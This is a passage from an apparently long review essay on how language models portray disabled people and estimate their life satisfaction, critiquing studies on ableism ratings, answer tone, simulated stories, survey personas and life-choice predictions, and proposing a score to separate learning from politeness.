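Gemini rated the comments as less toxic and less ableist than even the nondisabled people did. The other three models' toxicity ratings fell between the two groups', and GPT-4's looked close to the nondisabled people's. But all three rated the same comments as more ableist than the disabled people did. The groups are only about a point apart and each comment had few raters, so the exact values mean little, but the pattern is the same in all three models.

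One explanation is that these models had learned to recognise what people call ableism without learning how much it hurts. Disabled people gave almost the same average rating for both questions, as if a comment were toxic because it was ableist. But Phutane and colleagues defined both words for their human raters and not for the models, so the models may instead have been using a narrower definition of "toxic".

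The models also rated non-ableist comments as more ableist than disabled people did, so their high ableism ratings don't show that they had adopted disabled people's standards. On the 25 comments that were not ableist, disabled and nondisabled people gave nearly the same average rating, 2.23 and 2.25, while Claude averaged 3.62 and Llama 3.21. One of these comments protested that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people rated it 1.33, while Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama 6.0, apparently because it contained the slur. Claude's average was more than a point above disabled people's on both ableist and non-ableist comments, which suggests that it called too many things ableist in general.

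The models underestimated toxicity most when the comments were compliments. Disabled people gave an average toxicity rating of 9.67 to a comment telling someone to consider autism a gift because it makes you smart, while GPT-4 gave it 3.8. Disabled people rated a comment praising a blind person's fashion sense "even though you can't see" at 8.4, and Gemini rated it at 2.6. These comments resemble the post in which Gemini had an autistic person credit autism with special talents, and a model that underrates the toxicity of such praise can be expected to write it.

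Phutane and colleagues also asked 40 other disabled people to assess the models' explanations of why comments were ableist. The participants found many of the explanations generic, clinical or condescending. One comment claimed that blind people can't have light-sensitive migraines. Claude said the commenter misunderstood disability by treating it as "mutually exclusive or monolithic", a criticism that would fit almost any comment in the collection. A disabled participant explained that many legally blind people have some sight, a fact that could change the commenter's mind and that Claude left out.

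The disabled assessors evidently knew that a machine had written the explanations, and may have judged them more harshly for it. GPT-4's explanations averaged 12 words, compared with 35 for the disabled participants' own, so some of the vagueness may be due to brevity. But Gemini's explanations were about as long as the participants' own, and the participants liked them no better.

### The same question with and without a disability

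People mostly ask models for help, and mentioning a disability can change those answers too. For *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) wrote 234 ordinary questions with GPT-4o's help, such as how parents can support their children's education at home. They then rewrote each question nine times, once for each type of disability they studied, so one version might ask about children with vision impairments. Twenty-one models answered all the questions. The researchers used VADER to score the answers' tone, a second program to score how favourably the answers portrayed people, and another language model to judge accuracy and usefulness.

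For each measure they reported the share of pairs in which the answer about disability scored at least 5% lower than the ordinary answer:

Δ = (pairs in which the disability score is at least 5% lower) / (all pairs)

For tone, the disability version scored lower in 50% to 62% of pairs (Δ), depending on the model. Panda and colleagues take this as evidence of systematic bias, but the disability version would score lower in nearly half of the pairs even if mentioning a disability made no difference and scores merely varied from one answer to the next. A model at 50% may therefore have hardly any bias, though one at 62% does tend to sound gloomier when a disability is mentioned. The difference was clearest for hearing impairment, where the disability version had a lower tone in 67% of pairs. As with the Reddit study, an answer about impairments and barriers will contain more negative words even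 if there is nothing wrong with it.

The mistakes in content are more revealing. Llama-3.1-8B recommended wheelchair accommodations to people who couldn't see, and Braille and screen readers to people with hearing impairments. No deaf person would suggest a screen reader for deafness. Another answer invented a credit card for people with mental health problems. These errors come from treating disability as one condition with one set of remedies, a mistake that only outsiders would make, if people make it at all.

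Panda and colleagues conclude that larger models were more accurate but no less biased in tone or in how they portrayed people. Their evidence is weaker for the claim about accuracy than for the claim about bias. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of disability questions with lower quality scores fell from 57% for the smallest model, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable strengths of a model's connections), to 35% for the largest, with 32 billion. But the model with three billion did better than the largest, at 31%. Llama 3.1 did slightly worse with 70 billion parameters (48%) than with eight billion (45%), and GPT-4o, at 49%, was near the bottom of the 21 models tested. The researchers say they tested too few models above 30 billion parameters to draw conclusions about them, and the best models now are far more capable than any in the study.

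AccessEval compares the tone of the models' answers with the tone of their answers to other questions, not with anything disabled people wrote, so it can't show whether the models' tone was wrong. If disabled people's own advice on the same subjects were equally sober, the models' more sober tone would be accurate.

### Stories about other people

When models write about disabled people in the third person, they often portray helplessness rather than pride and gratitude. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* describes 120 simulated conversations in which four characters, one of them autistic, worked on a task together. GPT-4o-mini played all four. Interviewed afterwards, the characters described the autistic one as struggling and in need of accommodation, and the others as responsible for providing it. In Bombieri's study, 359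 of the same model's 360 posts were positive. The model could evidently portray disabled people either way, depending on whether it was speaking as a disabled person or placing one in a group.

The largest and most recent study of this kind, *Identifying Implicit Bias in LLM-based Chat AI Toward People with Intellectual Disabilities* (Coffey, Krahn and colleagues, 2026), used five popular systems to generate about 25,000 stories of people crossing a street, playing a sport, shopping or working. Half of the stories were about someone with an intellectual disability. According to Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It’s Not Always Accurate*, these characters were younger, more closely supervised and less involved in decisions. They were also more often portrayed as inspiring others, although the stories expressed hesitation about including them.

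Some of this could be realistic, because many people with intellectual disabilities have more supervision than other adults. The researchers compared the stories with stories about people without a diagnosis, not with accounts by people with intellectual disabilities, so they can't say how much supervision would have been accurate. They also used an AI system to code the stories, and it may be biased by the same assumptions it was meant to detect. But realism is a poor explanation for making a character younger when the prompt gave no age, which treats an adult as a child.

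These stories portray disabled people as both inspiring and dependent, and so do human outsiders. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people described children with Down syndrome as cheerful, affectionate and friendly, but hesitated about having them in ordinary classrooms. A model could therefore learn to idealise disabled people from outsiders' text alone.

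### Whose picture the words follow

None of these studies found that a model's account of disability matched disabled people's own. The direction of the error depends mainly on the task. Models tend to describe an idealised life when they speak as a disabled person, and a dependent one when they write about a disabled character. When they rate hostile comments, their ratings vary above and below those of both disabled and non-disabled people, and are closest to disabled people's when the comment is openly abusive.

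| Study | Models tested | Direction of the models' words |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B | Towards outsiders for impaired vision, but not clearly for ADHD |
| Bombieri and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mixtral 8x7B | Idealised, though sadder than posts that don't mention disability |
| Phutane and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 | Mostly between the groups on toxicity and beyond insiders on ableism |
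| Panda and colleagues | 21, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 | Somewhat gloomier when a question mentions disability, with no insiders to compare |
| *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism* | GPT-4o-mini | Dependent |
| Coffey and colleagues | ChatGPT, Claude and three others | Dependent and inspirational |

The stories about intellectual disability may come from recent models, but the other texts came from models that developers have since replaced, in some cases several times. Newer models may well write less sentimental posts.

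It is still unclear whether the idealised picture is a third one, separate from what outsiders believe. Outsiders who predict a low quality of life for disabled people in general may still write admiringly about one disabled person. Their admiration may even depend on that low expectation, since praising a man for going shopping implies that he wasn't expected to manage it. If so, the cheerful posts and the helpless characters would both come from outsiders' low expectations. Alternatively, post-training may have added the cheerfulness, which would explain why the models' nondisabled characters were so happy too.

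An experiment combining the designs of Wang and Bombieri could help to separate these explanations. Researchers would ask nondisabled people to write posts as a blind or autistic person, using the same prompts as the models, and ask disabled people to introduce themselves. If the nondisabled writers also wrote about journeys, gratitude and hidden talents, the models would be reproducing outsiders' ideas after all. If the nondisabled writers wrote about darkness and loneliness, as the blindfolded students might have, the cheerful tone of the models' posts would need another explanation, such as post-training.

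## Studies checking models' life-satisfaction estimates against survey answers

Several researchers have asked models to score a life out of 10 or to choose between two lives, then used survey answers to measure how far off the models were. But few of these surveys separate disabled people's answers from everyone else's.

### Predicting life satisfaction in 64 countries

In *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues used the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their circumstances and opinions. They randomly selected 1,000 respondents from each of 64 countries and turned each person's answers into a profile of up to 46 characteristics, such as age, income, health, religion and trust in the police. They then gave each profile, without the person's own life-satisfaction rating, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma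 3 27B, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and asked each model how satisfied the person was with life, from 0 to 10.

For comparison, the researchers used regression, a statistical method that estimates from data how many points to add or subtract for each characteristic. They fitted it to 80% of the respondents and tested it on the other 20%. Its predictions were too high or too low by an average of 1.37 points. Llama and GPT-4o mini missed by 1.57 points and Gemma by 1.80, with Claude in between. Pataranutaporn and colleagues call 0.43 points the average difference in error between the models and the regression, but that is the difference for Gemma, the worst of the four, while the difference for the two best models was 0.20 points.

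The regression had learned from about 51,000 real ratings and the models from none, so losing to it doesn't show that the models know little about life satisfaction. Gemma's result is still poor, because someone who guessed the average for everybody would also miss by about 1.8 points if the ratings followed a bell curve.

A mismatch in scales also put the models at a disadvantage. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), shows that the survey's scale ran from 1 to 10, while the prompts specified 0 to 10. The real average was 7.01, which is equivalent to 6.68 on a scale that starts at 0. GPT-4o mini's average of 6.93 therefore looks slightly too low but may have been slightly too high. The regression avoided this problem because it learned from ratings on the survey's scale. The mismatch might account for some of the 0.20 points.

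All the methods did worst on people who rated their lives at 4 or below, and the models did worse than the regression on this group. The models' predictions also varied less than the real ratings, with standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.4 points compared with 2.3. A model like this could get the average for a disability right and still miss the people who are miserable, such as the unhappy minority of locked-in patients in the French survey.

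### The penalty for poor health

All four models correctly gave lower ratings to people in poor health, but they lowered them too much. Pataranutaporn and colleagues fitted one regression to the real ratings and another to each model's predictions, then compared the effect of health in each, holding income, employment and the other characteristics fixed. The models also exaggerated the harm of unemployment and the benefit of education, and gave too little weight to income and to how much freedom people felt they had.

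Some of the exaggeration may come from the mismatched scales, since going from 1–10 to 0–10 stretches every difference by a ninth. But human outsiders erred in the same direction in the experiments, expecting lung disease and diabetes to lower ratings by nearly three times as many points as patients' ratings suggested. Health was only one of dozens of items in each profile, so the models made this mistake without a question that drew attention to illness.

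The models may also have counted the same harm twice. People in poor health tend to be poorer and to have less control over their lives, which also lowers their satisfaction. A model that had learned from its training text how much less satisfied ill people are overall might subtract that whole amount for illness, then subtract again for a low income listed in the profile. This would also explain the result for education, because educated people are more satisfied largely for reasons that the profiles listed separately. If so, the models' picture of ill people's lives was roughly accurate, and the error came from how they combined facts.

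Poor self-rated health is related to disability, but people often have one without the other. A woman who has used a wheelchair for twenty years may call her health very good, while a man with constant fatigue may call his poor without considering himself disabled. Mavaddat and colleagues interviewed stroke patients, some of whom called their health good despite significant disability.

The profiles didn't include disability and showed only that a person had called their own health poor. That is testimony, and often gloomy, because people in low spirits tend to give low ratings to everything. A disabled person who says their health is good would appear in this study as a healthy person, so the study can't identify the people about whom the disability paradox is most surprising.

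### Invented research and a true sentence

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also tested how models extend what they read to new cases. They had another AI model write fake research papers claiming, for example, that people who listen to unicorn voices daily are more satisfied with life and that people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They put the papers in the prompt and asked the models to rate the life satisfaction of people whose profiles mentioned either one of these oddities or one of five in between that the papers didn't mention, such as hearing messages from mythical beings or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet.

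GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama gradually lowered their ratings as the wording moved from the unicorn towards the dinosaur. The pattern reversed when the papers claimed the opposite, and papers about unrelated inventions produced no pattern. Claude's ratings changed only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. The published paper gives the number of prompts per model as 2,800 in one place and 8,400 in another, and the second figure matches the design it describes.

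The experiment doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that models rely on similar wording and don't understand the concepts. A person who believed that unicorn voices make people happy might sensibly expect fairy whispers to do the same, and there are no facts about fairies that would prove them wrong. But the result does suggest how a model could extend a finding about one disability to others. A model that has learned that people with paraplegia are happier than expected might raise its estimate for every condition described in similar terms, including some whose patients are not doing well.

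Claude had rated people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe about as satisfied as similar Americans, or more so, although the survey showed they were much less satisfied. In another experiment, the researchers accurately told Claude in the prompt that Sub-Saharan African countries tend to report lower average life satisfaction than many other regions. Claude's ratings for all four countries then fell below those for the United States, but the gap was smaller than in the survey.

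Claude's predictions also changed for the ten countries in the experiment that the sentence did not mention, including Brazil, Japan and Canada. The weight it gave to individual characteristics changed too. The control group received no extra sentence, so adding any sentence to the prompt could have caused some of these changes.

This resembles Walsh and Ayton's telling students how happy dialysis patients were, and in both cases the correction was only partial. The result suggests that a sentence telling a model how satisfied disabled people are with their lives would move its estimate towards their reports, and that researchers should check whether it also moved the estimates for everybody else. However, Claude had to lower its estimates, and a model might respond differently to the more surprising news that people are doing better than expected.

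If models blend their training text in proportion to how much each group wrote, they should make large errors about people who write little online. Consistent with this, the models were less accurate in countries where fewer people use the internet. But those countries are also poorer, and life satisfaction there may be harder for any method to predict, so the pattern only weakly supports this explanation.

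### Filling in a survey as a disabled person

Disability does appear in a smaller study by Bombieri and Rospocher (2025), *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling*. They told GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and OLMo 2 32B to act as a person living in the United States and fill in a survey of 13 questions. Each model did this 200 times in separate conversations, then another 200 times with each of six added descriptions, including "You are a person with a disability". The last question asked how satisfied the person was with life, from 0 to 10.

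With no description added, the models repeatedly produced nearly the same prosperous person, a white, US-born graduate who was employed full-time and never disabled. Average life satisfaction was 8.06 for OLMo, 8.00 for Gemini, 7.97 for GPT-4o-mini and 7.4 for Gemma. Americans who answered the survey that supplied the question averaged 5.96.

All four models gave lower life satisfaction when they answered as a disabled person. Gemma's average fell furthest, from 7.4 to 4.3.

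Bombieri and Rospocher treat the lower scores for disabled people as a stereotype, but lower scores alone don't support that, because disabled people in Britain also report lower satisfaction than non-disabled people. The size of the gap is better evidence, since Gemma's gap of 3.1 points is nearly three times the British gap of 1.1. Gemma also overestimated the satisfaction of Americans in general by more than a point, so a tendency to estimate low can't explain its low score for disabled people.

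The score may reflect more than disability. The model wrote all 13 answers together, and by the last question it had already given the person a marital status, education, job and income. It described disabled people as less educated and much poorer than the unspecified person, and often as divorced, which the unspecified person never was. A poor, divorced American might well be dissatisfied even without a disability. Disabled people do face some of these disadvantages, but the models added them without being told to and may have exaggerated them.

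The 200 runs are also much less varied than a sample of 200 people would be. Gemma's 200 questionnaires for the unspecified person contained only seven different sets of answers. Three of the four models made every disabled person a woman, although about half of disabled Americans are men. According to the census figures that Bombieri and Rospocher cite, 42% of disabled Americans are 65 or older. Three models never produced a disabled person of that age, and OLMo did so only 8% of the time. Gemma's 4.3 is therefore closer to a score for one or a few imaginary middle-aged women than to an estimated average for disabled Americans.

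The correction index can't be calculated from this study. The survey average of 5.96 covers all American adults, and the researchers had no separate figure for disabled people and no outsiders' predictions. Borrowing the British gap helps only a little. If M, O and I are all measured as distances below the same average for non-disabled people, the index becomes

c = (gap outsiders expect − model's gap) / (gap outsiders expect − reported gap)

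The reported gap is 1.1 points and Gemma's is 3.1, but the gap outsiders would expect is missing, and even the sign of c depends on it. If outsiders expected a gap of 2 points, c would be about −1.2, and Gemma's estimate would be much more pessimistic than theirs. If they expected 4, c would be about 0.3, and Gemma's estimate would be somewhat closer to the reported gap than theirs.

A better design would keep everything else about the person fixed. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, did this with questionnaires about work. They gave 37 models profiles based on 263 Lithuanian employees, then changed only one item in a profile. Changing the person's role moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46 between the groups. Changing education moved them by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44. So models don't always exaggerate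 the differences between groups. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė didn't test disability, but other researchers could add it to such a profile while keeping income and marriage the same.

### Cheerful posts and low scores

These low scores are hard to reconcile with the posts that Bombieri and colleagues collected. Both studies included GPT-4o-mini. Nearly all the posts it wrote as a disabled person were positive, yet in the survey it estimated lower life satisfaction for disabled people.

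The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different comparisons. The models' posts were cheerful compared with real Reddit posts, while the scores were low compared with the same model's scores for an unspecified person. When Bombieri and colleagues compared posts the models wrote as disabled people with posts they wrote as unspecified people, the former were slightly sadder, which agrees with the survey. The very low average of 4.3 came from Gemma, which wrote none of the posts. Nobody has yet shown that the same model both writes cheerful posts as a disabled person and rates that person's life satisfaction so low.

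The disabled people on Reddit wrote mostly negative posts, while disabled people in Britain rate their lives at 6.5 on average. The models' writing is far more cheerful than the Reddit posts, but Gemma's scores, at least, are far lower than the British average. The comparison is loose, because the Reddit users and the British respondents were different people in different countries, and people may go to a forum mainly on bad days. Still, it gives no sign that either the models' tone or their scores came from disabled people.

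The format of the task could be responsible, since introductory posts tend to be cheerful whoever writes them, while a questionnaire has no audience to impress. But models seem to give likable answers to questionnaires too. *Large Language Models Just Want to Be Liked*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes research in which models gave more likable answers once they had seen enough questions to recognise a personality test. This may help explain the scores near 8 for unspecified people. It makes the low scores for disabled people harder to explain by format alone, because the same questionnaire produced both. The order of the questions is a more promising explanation, since a model that has just answered that someone is poor and divorced is likely to answer that they are dissatisfied too.

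Post-training could also teach a model to write respectfully about disabled people without changing the estimate of their life satisfaction that it learned in pretraining. Human raters who judge a model's answers will mark down a demeaning paragraph about disability, but they have less reason to object to a life-satisfaction rating of 4 on the last line of a form. The models in both studies were post-trained assistants, so neither study can test this.

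Both results could instead come from outsiders' stereotypes, in which disability is a misfortune and the disabled person a hero for bearing it. The posts can describe both the hardship and the triumph, but a single number can't, so the model's estimate may reflect only the hardship. Nothing in the data favours this explanation over post-training, and both could easily contribute, with the model learning about the hardship and the triumph in pretraining and post-training making it favour the triumph.

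Each explanation predicts something different.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The conflict is only apparent | Readers guess the life satisfaction of each post's writer | Readers guess low scores despite the cheerful words |
| Order of the questions | Ask about life satisfaction first, or fix income and marital status | Scores for disabled people rise |
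| Post-training | Give both tasks to a base model and the assistant built from it | The base model's posts are gloomier, but its scores are similar |
| Stereotypes of hardship and triumph | Give both tasks to nondisabled people | They also write cheerful posts and give low scores |

The second experiment would be the easiest because it needs no new participants and no access to a base model. The fourth would be the most useful for the correction index because the nondisabled people's scores would nearly supply the missing O.

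### Choosing between two lives

The models discussed so far are old or small. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested the much stronger GPT-5.4, and its result seems to support using models to judge how people want to live. The researchers wrote 28 short biographies of fictional people, from childhood to death, varying details such as income and age at death. About 3,000 Americans read pairs of these biographies and chose which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4, instructed to answer as an adult American, chose between the same pairs. The researchers had not yet published the human answers, so the model could not have memorised them.

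GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Two people who read about the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person about 66% of the time when it answered at once and about 68% when it reasoned first. The paper reports this agreement as correlations of 0.22 between two people, and of 0.33 (answering at once) and 0.36 (reasoning first) between the model and a person.

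This doesn't mean the model knows people better than they know each other. Suppose 80% of people prefer life A and 20% prefer life B. Two people picked at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but someone who always picks the majority's favourite will agree with a random person 80% of the time. People are also inconsistent. When shown the same pair again about four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answered as if at random 30% of the time, and GPT-5.4 only 6% to 9%.

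After allowing for this, they estimate that the model identified the majority's true preference in 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and in 92% when it reasoned first. Both figures have a margin of error of more than 20 points, so the true rates could be as high as 100% or considerably lower than the estimates. GPT-5.4 also valued the 28 biographies much as people did, measured by how much extra income would make up for a less attractive life.

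Illness appears in every story, because each one gives the cause of death and the timing of any terminal illness. In the paper's sample story, a folk musician named Mia gets headaches and fevers and dies of bacterial meningitis four days after the diagnosis. But we can learn little from illness at the end of a life about living with a disability for decades. The researchers didn't vary disability, so if any of the 28 characters was disabled, the study couldn't separate the effect of the disability from that of the rest of the character's life.

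The researchers did vary one detail about health. Some stories mentioned that the person had been healthy before the final illness, for example by saying that Mia took great care of herself and was seldom ill. GPT-5.4 gave this remark about four or five times as much weight as people did, which would fit the exaggerated health penalty in the older models. But the estimated weight for people was so small and uncertain that the true value could be zero or nearly four times as large, so the difference may not be real.

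Suppose a story did mention paraplegia. Most of the Americans choosing between the lives would never have had it, so they would have to imagine it, as the healthy people in the dialysis study did. If they made the same mistake, most would avoid that life, and a model that identified the majority's preference would avoid it too. Abdel Haq and colleagues would count this as success, but the model would score near 0 on the correction index. One of their background questions shows the kind of opinion the model would have to match. It asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how well the statement "I would rather die than live with debilitating pain" described them, and the average was 6.8. People who live with such pain might answer differently, but the paper gives no separate figure for them.

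Testing models on official health-state values would raise the same problem. In *EQ-5D-5L value set for Norway* (2024), Garratt, Stavem and colleagues interviewed a representative sample of Norwegian adults, and the UK values also come from the general public. A model that reproduced such values exactly would have learned what the public thinks of illness, and it might also have memorised the published tables.

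Describing the respondent to a model may not solve this. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, sex, marital status and number of children, then added their answers to eight attitude questions. These details changed many of the model's choices but hardly improved its agreement with the respondents. Telling it that a respondent is disabled might likewise change its choices without bringing them closer to what disabled people choose.

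A follow-up study could easily add a sentence about a lasting disability to the biographies at random, as the researchers did with hardship at work. Disabled and nondisabled people could then be given the same choices as the model. If the two groups valued the life with the disability differently, comparing their values with the model's would show which group it matched more closely. But the groups might differ for reasons other than error, because a nondisabled person who chooses such a life for themselves has to imagine losing something.

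### Predicting what patients choose

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues used insiders' answers as the standard. They started with choices that people with a history of cancer had made between treatments differing in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. They used these data to build 50 synthetic patients, each with answers to 48 questions. They gave 28 of each patient's answers to GPT-4, which predicted the other 20.

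The model was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cheng and colleagues say this is about as accurate as the people who make decisions on a patient's behalf. The model was right 53% of the time when it had only five of the patient's answers, and 64% when it had ten.

GPT-4 therefore depended almost entirely on what the patient had already said. What it had learned about cancer patients in training was of little use for predicting an individual, although it could still have been accurate about what such patients choose on average. The synthetic patients may also have been easier to predict than real ones because they were more consistent. But the rise from 53% to 70% is evidence that a model can learn from an insider's testimony when the prompt contains enough of it, even if it learned little from the testimony in its training data.

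Treatment choices are only indirect evidence of how patients rate their lives. A patient may refuse a treatment because of its cost and be quite satisfied with life, or accept every treatment and be miserable. To get an M for the correction index, researchers could instead ask models the questions already used in the experiments on outsiders. For severe arthritis, the public's average health-state value was 0.25 before people heard from patients, and the patients' own average was 0.66. A model that gave 0.25 would score 0 and one that gave 0.45 would score about 0.5, though such values also measure fear.

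## Conditions that outsiders misjudge in other ways

Suppose a model estimated that disabled people in Britain rate their lives at 6.5 out of 10, as they told the ONS. It might have learned this from what disabled people write. But developers also train assistants to speak well of disabled people, and that training could produce the same answer by adding a point or two to outsiders' lower estimate. Testing disability alone can't separate these explanations, because both predict an estimate higher than outsiders'. Researchers also need to test conditions that are worse to live with than outsiders think. For those, learning from testimony should lower a model's estimate, while training to speak well of people should still raise it.

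### Trouble walking, depression and pain

Dolan and Kahneman argue in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health* (2008) that people's preferences between states of health are a poor guide to what living in those states is like. Their explanation, given in Dolan's *Using Happiness to Value Health* (2011), is that outsiders exaggerate how much patients think about their condition. Paraplegia affects well-being only when something draws attention to it, while the effects of many mental health problems are closer to constant. In *QALYs versus Experience* (2008), Kahneman lists depression, chronic pain and loud noise as conditions that people adapt to badly because they hold attention. If this is right, outsiders should be too gloomy about paralysis, but less gloomy, or even too cheerful, about depression.

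Dolan compared health problems using a survey of 1,173 Americans, who rated their satisfaction with life and reported any problems in the five areas of the EuroQol questionnaire. After adjustment for income, age, work and the other health problems, and with ratings converted to a ten-point scale, people with some trouble walking rated their lives 0.16 points lower than people with none. That difference could be due to chance. For moderate anxiety or depression, the difference was 1.34 points. Yet the British public had weighted these two problems about equally in time trade-offs from the 1990s.

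The contrast is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Trouble walking may make people depressed or stop them from working, and the adjusted figures leave out any harm it does in those ways. Anxiety and depression also overlap with dissatisfaction. Dolan had better data from a British panel survey that questioned many of the same people in 1999 and 2004. Comparing each person's answers in the two years reduced the apparent effect of poor mental health by a third to a half. The worst level of mental health still lowered satisfaction by about 1.5 points out of 10, compared with 0.9 for the worst physical limitations.

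These results show that outsiders misjudge how bad physical and mental health problems are relative to each other. They don't show that outsiders underestimate how bad depression is, because trade-off values and satisfaction ratings are on different scales. In the British data, mental health had about the same relative weight in the public's preferences as in people's satisfaction. The mismatch came from physical problems, which the public weighted too heavily.

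Trade-off studies show no sign of a reversal either. Elliott and Tsuchiya found none in their own data, and they cite a study by Jonker and colleagues (2017) in which people rated the problems described as less harmful, in all five areas of health, when their own were at least as bad. The safest conclusion is that outsiders' pessimism is smaller for depression than for trouble walking, and possibly absent, but whether it reverses is an open question.

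It is less clear whether outsiders misjudge pain. Kahneman expects people to adapt to it badly, but Dolan found that it mattered much more in the public's trade-offs than in people's reported happiness. The answer depends partly on how well-being is measured. Moderate pain was associated with life satisfaction 0.2 points lower out of 10, but with mood on the previous day about 0.5 points lower. People may feel pain all day and still give their lives a good rating, so a test that includes pain has to specify whether a model should estimate life satisfaction or mood.

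### Unemployment and other life events

Every year, respondents to the German Socio-Economic Panel rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10, and from 1991 to 2004 they also predicted how satisfied they would be in five years. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2017) compares the predictions people made in their first interview after a major event with their ratings five years later. Neither question mentioned the event, so the wording didn't prompt people to dwell on it.

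People who had just become disabled were too pessimistic by 0.20 points, though this result was only borderline statistically significant. The newly unemployed were too pessimistic by 0.21 points and the newly widowed by 0.63. People who had just separated or divorced made no clear error in either direction. Newlyweds were too optimistic by 0.13 points, though this result was weak too.

Unemployment looks much like disability in these figures, but the unemployment average includes people who soon found work. Those who stayed unemployed for five years did not become more satisfied over time, and their forecasts had been slightly too optimistic. People who remained disabled had been too pessimistic by 0.32 points. Long-term unemployment may therefore involve the opposite error, but few people in the panel stayed unemployed that long, and their over-optimism could be due to chance.

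These forecasters had already entered the condition, unlike the outsiders in most of the studies so far, so their errors are only weak evidence of what outsiders would predict. Someone who has never lost a job might be far gloomier about unemployment than someone who lost one last month, or might not realise how little people get used to it.

### Old age and youth

In *Hope I Die Before I Get Old*, Lacey, Smith and Ubel (2006) asked 273 Americans aged 21 to 40 and 269 aged 60 to 86 to rate their own happiness from 0 to 10, and to estimate the happiness of the average person at 30 and at 70. The older group rated itself happier, by about a third of a standard deviation as estimated from the test statistic. But both groups thought the average person is less happy at 70 than at 30.

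Older people who join internet panels may be unusually healthy. But a face-to-face survey of 1,036 people in Northern Ireland, summarised in the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*, did not show the expected decline with age. Those aged 55 and over averaged 7.86 and those aged 16 to 44 averaged 7.72, which is no clear difference.

The older participants expected a slightly steeper decline than the younger ones, even though they reported good lives themselves. An older woman may describe a happy week on her blog and also remark that old age is miserable. A model that learned the remark would repeat outsiders' mistake in an insider's words. The test should therefore use people's ratings of their own lives as its standard, not their opinions about their group.

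Young adults tend to be too optimistic about how satisfied they will be with their lives. *Unmet Aspirations as an Explanation for the Age U-shape in Human Wellbeing* (2013) matched 132,609 forecasts of life satisfaction with later ratings. Forecasts were 9.8% too high at age 21 and 4.5% too low at age 68.

| Condition | Who judged it | Direction and size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble walking | The public | Too pessimistic compared with mental health problems |
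| Depression or anxiety | The public | Less pessimistic than for trouble walking; a reversal is unproven |
| Chronic pain | The public | Disputed |
| Disability lasting five years | The newly disabled | Too pessimistic by 0.32 points |
| Unemployment lasting five years | The newly unemployed | Slightly too optimistic, perhaps by chance |
| Marriage | Newlyweds | Too optimistic by 0.13 points |
| Life at 70 | Younger and older adults | Too pessimistic; they expect a decline that ratings don't show |
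| The next five years | People aged 21 | Too optimistic by 9.8% |

### Pairing conditions to separate learning from politeness

Researchers could look for pairs of conditions that outsiders consider equally bad but insiders rate differently. Call the two conditions A and B, and let M again be the model's estimate and I the insiders' average. A learning score for the pair is then

b = (M for A − M for B) / (I for A − I for B)

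A model scores 0 if it gives every group the same rating or repeats outsiders' predictions, which are the same for both conditions. It scores 1 if it reproduces the full difference between the two groups of insiders. A bias toward politeness that adds a point to both estimates doesn't change the score.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. The learner moves 80% of the way from outsiders' predictions to insiders' reports. The polite model adds 1.5 points to every outsider prediction. The mixed model moves halfway to the insiders' reports and then adds 1 point.

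| Condition | Outsiders predict | Insiders report | Learner | Polite model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble walking | 5.0 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Depression | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 5.75 |
| Old age | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Long-term unemployment | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Learning score for both pairs | | | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

If researchers tested only trouble walking, the correction index would be 0.8 for the learner, 0.75 for the polite model and a perfect 1 for the mixed model. Testing depression as well would reveal the polite model's error, because its estimate for depression is 2 points too high. The mixed model has learned half of what distinguishes the four conditions, but its estimates are above outsiders' predictions for all of them. Checking whether estimates go up for some conditions and down for others would therefore miss some real learning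 that the score detects.

Politeness may raise ratings more for some conditions than for others. It is respectful to say that a wheelchair user can have a good life and that depression is serious, so a model trained to say both could score well without having learned anything from testimony. Some pairs should therefore involve conditions that don't call for tact. A cold climate and a noisy street might work, because Kahneman reports that climate has a negligible effect on life satisfaction while people adapt badly to noise. Researchers would first have to check that outsiders expect the two to be about equally bad.

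### Collecting the human answers and the model's

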